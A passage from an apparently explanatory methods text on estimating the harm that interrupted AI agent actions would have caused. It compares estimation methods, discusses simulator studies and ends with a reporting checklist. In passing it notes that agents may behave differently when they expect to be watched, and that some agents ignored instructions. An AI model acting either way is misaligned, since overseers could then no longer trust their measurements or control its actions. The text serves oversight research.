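The two estimates can still share an error. Both would predict no harm from the payments-server restarts described earlier, because the log didn't show the transfers in progress. Both would also miss damage that appears only after the company stops counting. And both may reflect how agents behave when they expect someone to be watching.

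Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if the investigator adjusted one to match the other. Weighting gave 6 harms until the company split the high-risk runs by whether the agent had ignored an instruction. If the company had tried ten different splits and kept the one that came closest to the 30 harms that replay gave, the match would be no evidence. The company should choose how to split the runs before it sees the replay results.

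Methods of the same kind share more errors than methods of different kinds. In Zhou and colleagues' study, most general-purpose simulated customers made the agent look more successful than people did, so an investigator comparing several of them could have found that they agreed on a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement among simulators makes a result less likely to depend on one model, but can't replace testing with people. The same caution applies to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which evaluates a driving test that needs less computation by how closely its scores follow those of an established simulator, nuPlan. A close match justifies using the new test in place of nuPlan, but any error in nuPlan carries over.

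Disagreement can be more useful because it helps locate an error. *AETHER* (2026) ran four driving systems through the same scenes twice, once with traffic that followed its recorded path and once with traffic that reacted to the car. Over 656 pairs of runs, reactive traffic reduced collisions that weren't the car's fault by about 28 per 100 runs. With recorded traffic, 98% of the 200 such collisions between vehicles were rear-end, and the car had braked hard just before only 6% of them. Most were probably false alarms caused by traffic that couldn't react.

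Collisions that were the car's fault rose by about 4 per 100 runs, a change small enough to be chance, so an investigator counting them can worry less about the choice of traffic. But both versions used the same scenes. If a scene left out a half-hidden cyclist, both counts would be wrong even though they agreed.

### What a report should state

Anyone who publishes a counterfactual estimate should give readers enough information to judge it:

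- What exactly the estimate measures: whether the overseer holds back once or for good, whether the AI expects to be watched, and how long the investigator keeps counting harm.
- How many runs there were, how many the overseer interrupted, and how many the investigator left out and why.
- The bounds without further assumptions, which for the company are 1.8% and 11.8%.
- Which version of the AI produced the continuations, what the investigator changed in the prefix, and which responses came from a simulator.
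- How many continuations came from each run, and an interval that allows for differences between runs.
- The results of placebo replays and hidden-ending tests, with the estimate both before and after any correction.
- Which kinds of case had no uninterrupted counterpart, such as commands that overseers always stop.
- How strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion.
- What the investigator fixed before seeing the outcomes, and every method they tried, including those that disagreed.
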